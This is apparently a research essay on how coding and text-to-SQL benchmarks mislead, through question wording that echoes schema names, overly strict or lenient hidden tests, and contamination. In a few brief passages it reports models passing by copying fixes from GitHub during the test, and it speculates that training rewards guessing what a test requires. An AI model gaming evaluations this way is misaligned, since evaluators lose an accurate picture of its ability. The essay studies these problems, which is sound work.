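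A maintainer might ask, "Does `cancel_booking` check `notice_hours` in `RefundPolicy` before it refunds anyone?" A newcomer on the support desk might ask, "Someone dropped out the night before. Why didn't they get their money back?" Both questions are about the same rule, and a full answer to either traces all four elements. The maintainer names three of them, for a rate of 0.75, while the newcomer names none, for a rate of 0.

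The figure depends on what counts as naming an element. If the newcomer had written "cancelled a booking", a strict rule would still give 0, but a rule that ignores underscores and word endings would count `cancel_booking` and give 0.25. Someone also has to decide which elements an answer needs, which is harder for code than for a database because two good explanations of the same behaviour may mention different functions.

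Suppose a company sells a tool that indexes every function, class, setting and table in the booking program. The tool can answer the maintainer's question by looking up three names and following a link to the fourth. For the newcomer's question, it first has to connect "dropped out" with cancellations and "the night before" with `notice_hours`.

The advantage grows when an answer needs several elements. Say the tool finds an element 95 percent of the time when the question names it and 60 percent of the time otherwise. If each search is independent and the question names k of the n elements, the chance of finding them all is

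0.95ᵏ × 0.60ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This gives 51 percent for the maintainer's question and 13 percent for the newcomer's. A rival tool that ignores names and finds each element 80 percent of the time would find all four in 41 percent of cases, which is worse on the maintainer's question but much better on the newcomer's. These figures assume that each element is found independently. In real searches, finding one element makes the linked ones easier to find, so 13 percent is probably too low.

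### Column names in database questions

Researchers have measured this effect best in text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query written in SQL. The effect is easier to measure there because the correct query lists the columns it needs.

Spider, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark from 2018, has 10,181 questions about 200 databases. Its question writers could see the database schema as they wrote, according to *KaggleDBQA* (Lee, Polozov and Richardson, 2021). As a result, many questions repeat column names word for word. *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "born state" for a column called `born_state`.

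*Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL* (Deng, Awadallah and colleagues, 2020) measured how often a question names every column that its query compares with a value, such as `department` in a search for the History department. In Spider's development set, 39.2 percent of the 1,034 questions did so. In eight older datasets, each about a single database, the figure ranged from 0 to 11.4 percent.

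This measure differs slightly from the schema mention rate. It is all or nothing, so a question that names two of three columns counts as zero, whereas its mention rate for those columns would be 0.67. It also ignores tables and any columns that the query uses in other ways.

Lee and colleagues tried to collect questions that depended less on the schema. They took eight databases from the data-sharing site Kaggle and had five people each write ten questions about every database. The writers saw a description of each column instead of its name and were told not to copy exact phrases from the column headings. They could still see the table names and ten sample rows from each table. SQL experts then wrote the queries separately. Lee and colleagues removed about a third of the 400 questions because existing systems could not handle questions of those kinds, which left 272.

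The table shows how often a question named all the items of each kind that its query used.

| Items named in the question | Spider development set | KaggleDBQA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Columns used to filter results | 39.2% | 8.7% |
| Columns that the query returns | 48.2% | 24.6% |
| All columns except those returned | 33.1% | 6.8% |
| Values, such as a place name | 91.0% | 73.5% |

Hiding the names probably explains only part of the difference. Many columns in the Kaggle databases have names like `t_fed_rev`, which few people would type into a question even if they had seen them.

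The writers also borrowed words from the descriptions. The description of `t_fed_rev` is "Total federal revenue through the state to each school district", and one question asks which district in Wisconsin received the most "federal revenue through state". On average, 56 percent of the columns needed for a query had a description that shared at least one word with the question, not counting common words such as "the". Only 5 percent had a description that shared a three-word phrase. Single words were a weak clue to which columns a query needed, because they matched an average of 4.7 columns that it did not need and only 1.1 that it did. Showing descriptions therefore weakened but did not remove the link between the questions and the schema.

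RAT-SQL, one of the best text-to-SQL systems at the time, answered 13.56 percent of KaggleDBQA's test questions correctly. It reached 26.77 percent with the column descriptions and a few example questions from each database. These scores don't isolate the effect of the missing names, because KaggleDBQA also has more complex queries and more obscure column names than Spider.

### Taking the names out

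Deng and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect with Spider-Realistic, a set of 508 Spider questions that they reworded without changing the correct queries. For example, "How many pets have a greater weight than 10" became a question about pets that "are over 10 lbs", which no longer names the column `weight`. They kept the names of the columns that a query returns in the questions. The share of questions that named every column that the query compares with a value fell from 39.2 percent in Spider's development set to 1.8 percent in Spider-Realistic.

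They tested RAT-SQL with two language models for interpreting the question and the schema. One was BERT, a general-purpose model from Google. The other was STRUG, their own model, trained on about 120,000 pairs of sentences and web tables to recognise which column a phrase refers to. Some versions of the system had access only to the schema, while others could also use the data in the tables.

| Version of RAT-SQL | Spider development set | Spider-Realistic | Drop in points |
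|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT, schema only | 69.8% | 52.4% | 17.4 |
| STRUG, schema only | 74.2% | 60.3% | 13.9 |
| BERT, schema and data | 72.3% | 62.1% | 10.2 |
| STRUG, schema and data | 74.9% | 65.3% | 9.6 |

Access to the data makes up for some of the column names missing from the questions. If a question mentions "History", a system that can look inside the tables may find that word in the `department` column, even if the question never mentions departments. Without a useful match, the system can make serious errors. When asked for the names of tournaments with more than ten matches, the BERT version failed to connect "tournaments" with the column `tourney_name` and returned players' first names.

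The drops overstate the effect of the wording, because the 508 questions come from a more complex part of Spider. A cleaner test would compare the original and reworded versions of the same 508 questions.

The comparison between BERT and STRUG is more reliable because both answered the same questions. With the schema only, STRUG's lead grew from 4.4 points on Spider to 7.9 on Spider-Realistic. The column names in Spider's questions may therefore have hidden part of STRUG's advantage. But the first author of the paper reworded all 508 questions himself, and STRUG was his team's system, so Spider-Realistic could have its own task-author bias. STRUG also did better than BERT on most of the eight older datasets, which other people wrote, although both scored close to zero on several of them.

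### Newer models and the same test

Later systems lose less accuracy when the questions no longer repeat names from the schema. *SQL-of-Thought* (Chaturvedi, Chadha and Bindschaedler, 2025) lists five earlier systems built on ChatGPT or GPT-4 that scored 4.0 to 8.4 points lower on Spider-Realistic than on Spider. The paper's own system, which uses Claude 3 Opus, lost 1.4 points, from 91.59 to 90.16 percent. It scored 82.01 percent on Spider-Syn, which replaces words in the Spider questions with synonyms.

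The 1.4-point loss may be an underestimate. As described, the system runs its query, compares the result with the correct answer and tries again if they differ. A real user would not have the correct answer. These retries raise the score on both sets, and they could help most on the questions where the system first chose the wrong column. On a sample of 100 Spider questions, accuracy fell from 95 to 85 percent without the correction step.

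A smaller model's score dropped even less. In *SQLoom*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to match each phrase in a question with the right piece of SQL and to reject similar but wrong pieces, such as a column with a related meaning. The model scored 88.7 percent on Spider's development set and lost at most 0.6 points on Spider-Realistic, Spider-Syn and Spider-DK, a version that requires outside knowledge. Systems that call a large model several times per question lost 8.9 points on Spider-Syn and between 8.8 and 12.1 on Spider-DK.

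So a system can learn to work without the names, at least on databases like Spider's. Qwen3-1.7B had trained on a corrected version of Spider's training questions. It also received written descriptions of the tables and how they relate, which a company's database may not have.

Contamination could also make the losses look smaller. Spider has been public since 2018, and Spider-Realistic keeps Spider's correct queries. A model that has memorized the query for an original question may also produce it for the reworded version, even if it can't identify the right column from the new wording.

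Neither replication tested Spider-Realistic on one of the leading models of 2026. A newer benchmark did include GPT-6 Sol, but it measured how well models handle ambiguity. In *ARCS*, Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with several reasonable interpretations and let them ask a simulated user what was meant. GPT-6 Sol produced the right result for 51.77 percent of the tasks, and for 74.60 percent when it received the intended interpretation at the start. The 23-point difference shows the effect of having to resolve the ambiguity. It doesn't show the effect of missing column names, because the study did not compare questions with and without them. In addition, GPT-4.1 drafted the questions with access to the database schema, and people then selected and revised them.

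Rewording a benchmark question can make it ambiguous, because a column name sometimes carries information that the question needs. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that "What is the capacity of O2 Arena?" has two possible answers if the database lists seated and standing capacity separately. If rewording removes the only clue to the intended column, a model may give a reasonable answer and still be marked wrong, so the drop in its score would come partly from an unfair question.

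### Code and its documentation

Code search has a similar problem. Researchers need many queries paired with the right code to train and test search systems, and documentation is a convenient source. In *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019) used each function's documentation as the query and the function itself as the correct result.

For the sports centre's `cancel_booking`, that description might be "Cancel a booking and refund the customer if the refund policy allows it". It repeats the names of the function and the class it uses, probably because the same person wrote the code and the description at the same time. Someone searching for the function would not have seen the code or the description. Husain and colleagues acknowledged that descriptions and search queries differ in vocabulary, so they added a test with 99 more realistic queries and had experts judge the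 results.

A simpler model that was good at matching keywords did better on these queries than the models that did best on documentation, and an ordinary keyword search was competitive. So realistic queries can also share useful words with the code, and a question set with no shared words could be as unrepresentative as one made from documentation.

The language model that wrote Code-QA-Bench's questions had seen the code, much as Spider's question writers had seen the schema, so questions like the one about `_normalize_path` are unsurprising.

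Bug reports give a rough idea of how much a name can help in a repository. In the file-naming test by Liang and colleagues, where models saw no code, the average success rate on SWE-bench Verified was 67.0 percent, or 58.5 percent without the issues that contained a file path or import statement. About 27 percent of the issues contained one, so the success rate on those must have been about

(67.0 − 0.73 × 58.5) / 0.27 = 90 percent

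The 31-point difference is at best an upper estimate for a coding agent. A path in the issue may be the answer to this test, and an agent with repository access could search for the file. The two groups of issues may also differ in other ways.

### Questions chosen by a tool's builders

The risk of bias is greater when the people who build a tool also write its test. In *LogicLens*, Usai, Montagnini and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that combines several repositories into one graph. The graph's entries are projects, pieces of code and business concepts such as an order, and its links show how they are related. To test the tool, its builders worked with experts to write 30 questions about a company's software.

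A human expert rated 69.5 percent of the tool's answers as highly accurate, but gave that rating to none of the answers from a simpler baseline, which searched the code for passages similar in meaning to the question. The percentages in the paper fit a total of 23 questions better than 30, since 16 out of 23 is 69.6 percent and no whole number out of 30 comes as close. The baseline's accuracy ratings add up to 91 percent, so about two of its answers seem to have no rating.

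One published question, "Why am I getting an InvalidConfig error in the API project?", names a project, which is one of the graph's entry types. Another, "Which modules handle authentication?", uses more ordinary words. The paper gives too few examples to estimate how often the questions mention the schema, and it does not discuss whether the choice of questions favoured the tool.

That choice involves more than wording. One of the three groups of questions requires the system to connect information from different parts of the code, which is what the graph is for. Developers do ask such questions, but including more of them in a test will increase the graph's advantage.

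In *MSRBot*, Abdellatif, Badran and Shihab (2019) evaluated a chatbot they had built to answer questions about a project's history, such as who changed a file or which commits fixed a bug. They acknowledged that they might have chosen questions that suited the bot, and described three safeguards. They arbitrarily selected the bot's 15 supported questions from several earlier studies of what developers ask. The 12 participants, all graduate students, could word their questions as they liked and did not know which questions the bot supported.

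The participants completed 109 of 120 tasks (90.8 percent) correctly with the bot. When they could use any other method for the same tasks, they completed only 25.2 percent correctly.

The safeguards gave the wording some variety, but the builders still controlled the topics. Every task came from one of the bot's 15 supported questions, so the results provide little evidence about questions outside that list. Abdellatif and colleagues noted that the task descriptions could also influence the wording. One task was to "ask about the commits that fix HHH-6574", which supplies both the database term "commits" and the bug's number.

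The failures show how much the bot depended on familiar wording. One participant asked "how many of June 2018 bugs are fixed", and the bot misunderstood. The participant then asked for the percentage of bug fixes that had introduced new bugs in that month, which closely matches one of the supported questions, and got the right answer. The second question was also more precise, which may partly explain why it worked.

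### Questions from a public forum

RepoProbe's questions come from people who wanted an answer and had no part in building the systems under test. Yang and colleagues chose GitHub Discussions over issues because issues often contain error messages and file names that lead straight to the relevant code. They collected 5,233 answered discussions from projects created since the start of 2024. Language models and human reviewers then removed unsuitable ones, leaving 500 questions about 50 repositories.

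| Test | Who chose the topics | Who worded the questions | Questions |
|---|---|---|---:|
| LogicLens | Builders and experts | Builders and experts | 30 |
| MSRBot | Builders, from earlier studies | Participants | 156 |
| RepoProbe | Forum users | Forum users, with a model adding material to some items | 500 |

The best of the 20 models on RepoProbe, GPT-5.2, earned 62.7 percent of the available points and fully answered 26 percent of the questions. In Code-QA-Bench, four models averaged 0.857 on questions about code they could read. The two benchmarks differ in their repositories, models and grading rules as well as in who wrote the questions, and any of these could contribute to the difference in scores.

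RepoProbe has selection effects of its own. People who post in a project's forum have usually tried the software already, and some know its code well. The collection includes only questions with an accepted answer, and the reviewers rejected more than half of the candidates they saw, mostly because a model could answer them without understanding the repository. This selection makes the test harder than a random sample of forum questions would be.

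Grading can also reintroduce the project's vocabulary. A language model wrote a checklist for each question from the accepted answer, which often came from someone who knew the project. If the checklist requires a particular class name, a correct explanation in plain words may lose points, even though the question never used that name.

No study has directly measured this bias for questions about repositories. Code-QA-Bench, LogicLens, MSRBot and RepoProbe do not report a schema mention rate, and none gives the same tools two versions of the same question, one with the names and one without. The database results make an effect likely, but its size could be quite different for a coding agent that can search and read files. RepoProbe would be a good place to start measuring, because 275 of its questions had no outside material added. The bias could also be measured with a crossed comparison,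 in which the builders of competing tools and independent users all write questions for every tool.

### Habits other than naming

Authors can leave a pattern in their questions even if they avoid every name in the schema. One person may always ask about exceptions to a rule, for example, while another prefers questions answered with a list.

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three language-understanding datasets in which a small number of paid annotators had written most of the examples. Models did better when the input identified the annotator who had written each example. They could also learn to recognise the most productive annotators from the text. The models often did worse on examples from annotators whose work was not in the training data.

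None of the datasets was about code, but the same thing could happen to a team that writes 50 questions about its repository, uses 40 to improve a tool and keeps 10 for the final test. The tool has not seen those 10 questions, but it has been tuned to the habits of the people who wrote them, so its score could be too high for questions from anyone else. A test set written by a single language model carries a similar risk, however large it is, because all the questions come from the same author.

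### When the experts are the users

Maintainers can reasonably object that expert wording is realistic if experts will use the tool. Someone who has worked on the booking program for years will ask about `notice_hours`. For such users, removing the name would make the test less accurate, and a tool that handles these questions well deserves its score. Abdellatif and colleagues gave a similar reason for supplying bug numbers, which someone working on the project would know but their participants could not be expected to.

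The objection depends on who the users are, and builders often intend their tools for a wider group. Usai and colleagues want their tool to help people who are not deeply familiar with a system. Two of the most experienced participants in the MSRBot study thought that less technical staff, such as project managers, would benefit most from the bot. Questions written in a maintainer's vocabulary are a poor test of how well a tool serves either group.

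Experts also ask differently when they are looking for something they don't know. A maintainer who writes a test question usually has the answer in mind and may have the code open. The same person, trying to fix a refund problem in a colleague's code, may not know that `RefundPolicy` exists. Questions recorded during ordinary work would show how often experts use exact names, and a benchmark for experts could then use exact names equally often.

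## Expert reviews of tests and tasks taken from maintainers' work

A maintainer's wording and design choices can enter a benchmark through its hidden tests as well as its questions. When maintainers accept a bug fix, they usually want a test that will fail if someone later undoes the fix. The person who wrote the fix normally writes the test too, and can call a new function by name or check a new error message word for word. This does no harm within the project, because a contributor who prefers another name can change the test along with the code.

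A benchmark reuses a test unchanged to grade other solutions, so the test has to separate every correct solution from every wrong one, although its author wrote it only to check one particular change. OpenAI adds that issues and pull requests come from long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the problem description, the merged code and the tests do not always match.

### Requirements that appear only in the tests

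The task pylint-4551 concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The issue is a request for it to read type hints, notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the pull request added but whose name does not appear in the issue. If a model's solution draws the right diagrams with a function called `read_type_hint`, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file.

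The task sympy-18199 has a different fault. Its tests cover three issues, but models are asked to fix only one. That issue concerns SymPy's function `nthroot_mod`, which looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue reports that the function misses the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, with a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17, both a and 0⁵ leave a remainder of 0. The pull request fixed all three issues together, and OpenAI found that models often fixed the one they were given and then failed the tests for the other two.

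A model that follows the project's conventions can fail as well. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, describe a Django issue about a date field that crashes when someone submits a very large number. The field returns the submitted values for other invalid dates, so a careful developer would probably make it do the same here, but the hidden test accepts only the text `0-0-0`.

### How many tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed

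For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers judged 59.4 percent of the tasks, or about 82, to be seriously flawed. About 49 had tests that required a particular implementation, as in the pylint task. About 26 tested behaviour that the description left out, as in the SymPy task, and about seven had other faults.

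The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16 percent of all 500. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. o3 passed those consistently, so their tests are not impossible to pass, but some may require a detail that o3 remembered or guessed.

Using many reviewers also makes false alarms more likely. If six engineers each independently objected to 5 percent of sound tasks, about 26 percent of those tasks (1 − 0.95⁶) would draw at least one objection. The result depends heavily on the second team, and OpenAI does not report how often that team overruled an objection.

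Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, read the code and the discussions around each change for all 500 tasks and found a mismatch between the issue and the pull request in 68 of them, or 13.6 percent. In 30 tasks, the largest group, the pull request was incomplete or introduced new bugs. In 22, it did more than the issue asked. In 18, developers added to or changed the request in a later discussion that the model does not receive. Some tasks belonged to more than one group.

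Mismatches were most common among the 34 tasks that all 131 systems on the leaderboard had failed. Of these, 14 (41 percent) had a mismatch, compared with 5.7 percent of the tasks that more than 100 systems had solved. Removing the 68 tasks raised scores by an average of 2.8 points and changed the rank of 84 systems, mostly by one or two places.

Aggarwal and Hu looked only for overly strict tests. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's issue and tests, and asked whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that the tests would reject. They counted a task as flawed only if both models flagged it, as they did for 117 of the 500 tasks (23 percent). The best 30 systems solved 31 percent of these tasks on average and 88 percent of the others.

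This method was tested on 206 tasks that had been classified from earlier evidence. Together, the two models flagged 89 percent of the flawed tasks and 4 percent of the sound ones. But at least 90 percent of the top systems had solved each of the sound tasks, so the false alarm rate may be higher on hard tasks.

They also loosened the tests of the flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61 percent passed. Some of the patches that passed are probably wrong, because loosening a test can also let faulty code through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced a model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 percent of the failed patches then passed.

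The counts differ partly because the teams looked for different things. Wang and colleagues found only one task whose test required exact text that was missing from the issue. Aggarwal and Hu counted any unstated choice that the tests enforced, including names, return values and the order of a list. Developers may never have discussed such a choice, so comparing the issue with the pull request would not always reveal it.

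In a 2025 analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain had estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks were flawed. That would be 25 to 50 tasks, well below OpenAI's figure of 82. Epoch AI now lists the benchmark as "Flawed".

### The audits of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, was supposed to reduce this problem. It adds a list of requirements and the names of new functions to each issue.

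In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, their tests and earlier attempts by models. OpenAI then reviewed these 286 in two ways. In the first review, software agents inspected each repository and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the public tasks. In the second, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent.

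The two reviews were not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts could be too low. OpenAI's overall estimate of about 30 percent lies between the two reviews' figures, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

An independent audit by Kim is more conservative. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports in its appendix that 112 tasks were removed based on Kim's published results. For 83 tasks, mechanical checks had found evidence of an unclear or unpredictable requirement. For another 26, models from two different developers had both labeled the description incomplete. For the last three, the reference solution failed when Kim ran the grader separately.

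In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) then repaired the benchmark with 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours on it. They changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66 percent. This figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 30 percent because it includes 247 tasks with problems in the grading software or computing environment and 21 with minor edits or no confirmed fault. The other 212 tasks, 29 percent of the benchmark, had unstated requirements, contradictions, leaked solutions or inadequate tests. That share is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the tasks may not be the same.

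Unstated requirements were the most common of these faults, affecting 141 tasks. In one, the instructions told the model to use a folder's name when an application had no other name. Two systems did so and reported `Sample.app`. The test expected `Sample`, because the original developer's code removed the `.app` ending.

| Review | Benchmark | Faulty tasks | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---:|---:|
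| OpenAI, February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | about 82 | 16% |
| Wang and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 68 | 14% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | SWE-bench Verified | 117 | 23% |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | SWE-bench Pro | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI, engineers | SWE-bench Pro | 249 | 34% |
| Kim | SWE-bench Pro | 112 | 15% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | SWE-bench Pro | 258 | 35% |
| Dan and colleagues, all repairs and removals | SWE-bench Pro | 480 | 66% |

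Strict tests are even more common where nobody has screened the tasks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set built much like SWE-bench. In 1,091 of them, or 48 percent, the tests rejected a fix that the reviewing models rated correct. Models from two developers agreed on 963 of these cases. The audit confirmed the rejections by running each alternative fix against the tests, but it relied on the models to judge whether the fix was right.

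Tests do not always enforce requirements that a task description leaves open. *TestJack* (2026) found that the descriptions of 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, left at least one requirement open. Most models that passed the official tests for these tasks had ignored that requirement.

### When memory supplies the missing requirement

Overly strict tests and contamination reinforce each other, because a model that has seen the fix can meet a requirement that the task never states. GPT-5.2 met such a requirement by recalling Django's `edit_only` parameter. In the reasoning OpenAI published, the model also wrote that the code it was given might predate the parameter and that "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

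The benefit of exposure, d, can therefore be much larger on a task with a strict test. Suppose a model solves 80 percent of fair tasks without having seen them, but guesses the unstated name that a strict test requires only 5 percent of the time. If memory raises its success rate to 90 percent on both kinds of task, exposure adds 10 points on fair tasks and 85 points on strict ones. A model that had seen the fixes for half of the 82 flawed tasks would pass about 35 more of them, which would add about 7 points to its score on SWE-bench Verified.

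OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen over the preceding six months. OpenAI also states that models are more likely to solve problems they saw in training, but it published no success rates for seen and unseen tasks. Its memory probe showed that models could recite some fixes, but did not measure whether having seen a task made them more likely to solve it.

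### What a score of 97 percent implies

Claude Opus 5's score of 97 percent in September 2026 means that it failed 15 of the 500 tasks. Even if all 15 were among the 82 that OpenAI had judged flawed, the model must have passed at least

82 − 15 = 67

of them. Two other models came close, according to Vals AI. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed 18 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19, so they passed at least 64 and 63 of the flawed tasks. With the same supporting program, GPT-5.2 had failed 121, enough to include all 82.

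Some of OpenAI's labels may be wrong. When Dan and colleagues had engineers check 200 tasks that automated audits had flagged in SWE-bench Pro, the engineers rejected the objections to 45 of them. Most of the rejected objections claimed that the instructions gave away the solution, so objections to strict tests may be wrong less often. If OpenAI's labels were wrong at the same rate, about 64 flawed tasks would remain, and Claude Opus 5 would have passed at least 49 of them. Even if only 50 tasks were flawed, the upper end of Brand and Denain's estimate, it would have passed at least 35 of them. Wrong labels can explain part of the result, but they would have to be very common to explain all of it.

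Good guessing is a more serious alternative. A test can reject many correct solutions and still accept the one a model is most likely to write. For example, pylint's code already had a function called `get_visibility`, which makes `get_annotation` a less surprising choice. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks where their judges objected to an unstated choice, such as an exact error message or a fixed order for a list, but nearly all the top systems passed. The systems may have shared the maintainers' habits, or they may have seen the fixes.

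Training could make models better at such guesses. If nearly half the tasks in a set like SWE-Gym have overly strict tests, reinforcement learning on them rewards a model for predicting what a maintainer's test will require. That skill could carry over to new tasks built in the same way, but it would be of little use to someone who wants a working fix and does not care what the function is called.

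Models are also more likely now to pass from memory, because the answers are easier to find. OpenAI's article includes the name `get_annotation` and describes what the hidden tests for the SymPy task cover. A model trained on the article could pass both tasks without having seen either pull request.

A model may also look up a fix during the test. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model with internet access solved 351 tasks in SWE-bench Pro by copying solutions from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. Vals AI ran models in isolated cloud environments with a command line as their only tool, but does not say whether they could reach the internet.

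The score alone cannot show how much each of these explanations contributes. The most informative tasks are those where good practice would produce a different answer from the expected one. A model that follows Django's existing code would return the submitted values for an enormous date, so a model that returns `0-0-0` has probably seen the fix. Passing the pylint task is weaker evidence of this, since the expected name fits a pattern. Researchers could also measure guessing directly by giving the same models new tasks with equally strict tests. If a model passed 80 percent of the old strict tasks and 30 percent of the new ones, guessing would explain less than half of its success on the old ones.

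### Tests that accept wrong solutions

Maintainers' tests can also be too lenient, because a test written for one known fix may miss mistakes its author never considered. In one SWE-bench Pro task, a model has to add a cache, which stores results so that a program can reuse them. Dan and colleagues found that the tests checked only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

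OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-bench Pro differed most on this fault. The engineers considered it the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the agent-assisted review.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified. They had it test lines of code that the original tests missed, then write plausible but wrong patches to find tests that would catch them. Of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 systems that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.8 percent) failed the new ones. The score of the first-place system fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which moved it to fifth.

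Some of these rejections are debatable. One issue is a request for a new way to pass a password from Django to a database program. The stronger test uses a number instead of text as the password, and 25 patches that had passed before now fail. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords, so the new test might be too strict. They included a step to loosen tests that rejected correct alternatives, but relied on a language model to decide which alternatives were correct.

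Lenient tests raise the total score, and strict tests lower it. The new tests lowered the top 30 scores by 14.6 points on average, while Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would raise their top 30 by about 7 to 12 points. If both corrections were right and applied to the same systems, a typical score would be only 3 to 8 points too high. An individual system's score could be much further off, because the two kinds of error affect different tasks.

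### Issues that contain the solution

Sometimes the model can copy the answer from the task description. In *SWE-Bench+* (2024), Aleithan, Xue and colleagues reviewed 251 GPT-4 patches that had passed tasks in the original SWE-bench. For 82 of them (33 percent), the issue or the comments below it gave the solution. One SymPy issue contained the exact code needed. The solution was also given in 37 of the 112 tasks (33 percent) that the same system had solved in SWE-bench Verified.

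These figures include solutions in later comments, which SWE-bench does not normally show to the model, so the share of answers the model could copy is probably smaller. The figures also cover only tasks that GPT-4 solved, and a task is more likely to be solved if its description contains the solution.

Django's username task has this fault because Grosse's report proposed a working replacement pattern. The task is still realistic, since people who report bugs often suggest a fix. But success on such a task only shows that a model can carry out a suggestion, which is different from finding the cause of a bug. A patch that matches the gold patch can also look memorized, so a researcher has to check whether both patches came from the suggestion in the issue.

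Attempts to make strict tests fairer can also give away part of the solution. The extra requirements in SWE-bench Pro sometimes described the original solution file by file. Dan and colleagues found 22 tasks whose instructions revealed part of the solution or the tests. Their engineers also rejected 26 objections of this kind, so even reviewers who can see all the material may disagree about how much a description should reveal.

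### What maintainers would accept

Maintainers can judge a finished patch without relying on a test they wrote for a different patch. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models released between 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch, and decided whether they would accept it into the project or ask for changes.

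METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human-written patches. The projects had already accepted all of these, but the maintainers now accepted only about 68 percent. METR used this rate as a baseline for how strict and inconsistent the maintainers were. If they accepted 34 percent of a model's patches, for example, METR adjusted the figure to 34 / 68, or 50 percent.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 points lower than the rate at which the patches passed the tests, compared with 34.9 points lower before it. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58 percent of tasks, while the maintainers would have accepted about 23 percent, or 33 percent after adjustment.

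The gap is convincing, but its size is uncertain. With only 47 human patches, the true baseline could plausibly lie between 54 and 80 percent. That uncertainty alone would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points, and METR's error margins don't include it. The gap also varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer made all the decisions.

The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the problem or for breaking other code, which confirms that the tests were too lenient. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. Those patches may still work, and a company with different standards might accept them. A maintainer's review therefore avoids the quirks of a single test but still reflects one project's preferences.

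Some conditions favoured the models, because METR removed leftover debugging files from their patches and told the maintainers not to require new tests. Other conditions were harder than in normal work, because a model had one attempt and could not respond to comments. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. It found weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was barely distinguishable from noise when METR compared only the models that were the best available at their release.

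For its main result, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. This is hard to reconcile with Aggarwal and Hu, whose figures imply that the tests wrongly rejected at least a quarter of the top systems' failed attempts. METR did not choose the 31 patches at random, and with so few issues the true rate could be as high as 19 percent. Its maintainers may also have rejected working patches that a looser test would accept. Asking maintainers to review the patches that passed only after Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests would show which estimate is more accurate.

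## Keeping benchmark tasks out of training data

A model that has never seen the fix cannot pass an overly strict test from memory. Benchmark designers have several ways to keep tasks and fixes out of training data, but most depend on something outsiders cannot check, such as a model's training cutoff or its developer's willingness to filter the data.

### Tasks newer than the cutoff

Training data cannot contain a fix written after the developer collected the data. In *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues looked for the effect of the training cutoff in programming problems from Codeforces, a contest site, and mathematical puzzles from Project Euler, both of which have published new problems for years. Among problems older than GPT-4's cutoff of September 2021, the model did better on those that appeared more often on GitHub, even after allowing for difficulty. Among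 newer problems, this link disappeared. This is what one would expect if using only tasks newer than the cutoff keeps them out of training data, although the newer problems had also had less time to spread on GitHub, which makes a link harder to detect.

Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Longtail-SWE*, built a pipeline that can limit collection to tasks created on or after a chosen date. They used it to make a benchmark of 202 tasks in 13 programming languages that other benchmarks seldom cover, such as Haskell and Kotlin. They say they cannot rule out overlap between these tasks and training data, because developers often do not disclose training cutoffs and a model's release date does not reveal its cutoff. Even a stated cutoff can mislead, as with GPT-4, which Roberts and colleagues note was trained on a small amount of data from after its cutoff.

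Fresh tasks are also scarce. Dobrovolskii and colleagues started with 3,261 candidates, and 533 remained after they built working environments, repaired the tasks and reviewed them. Selection for difficulty and a final check left 202. If only a tenth of the candidates had been newer than a particular model's training data, the same process would have produced about 20 tasks, which is too few to compare models.

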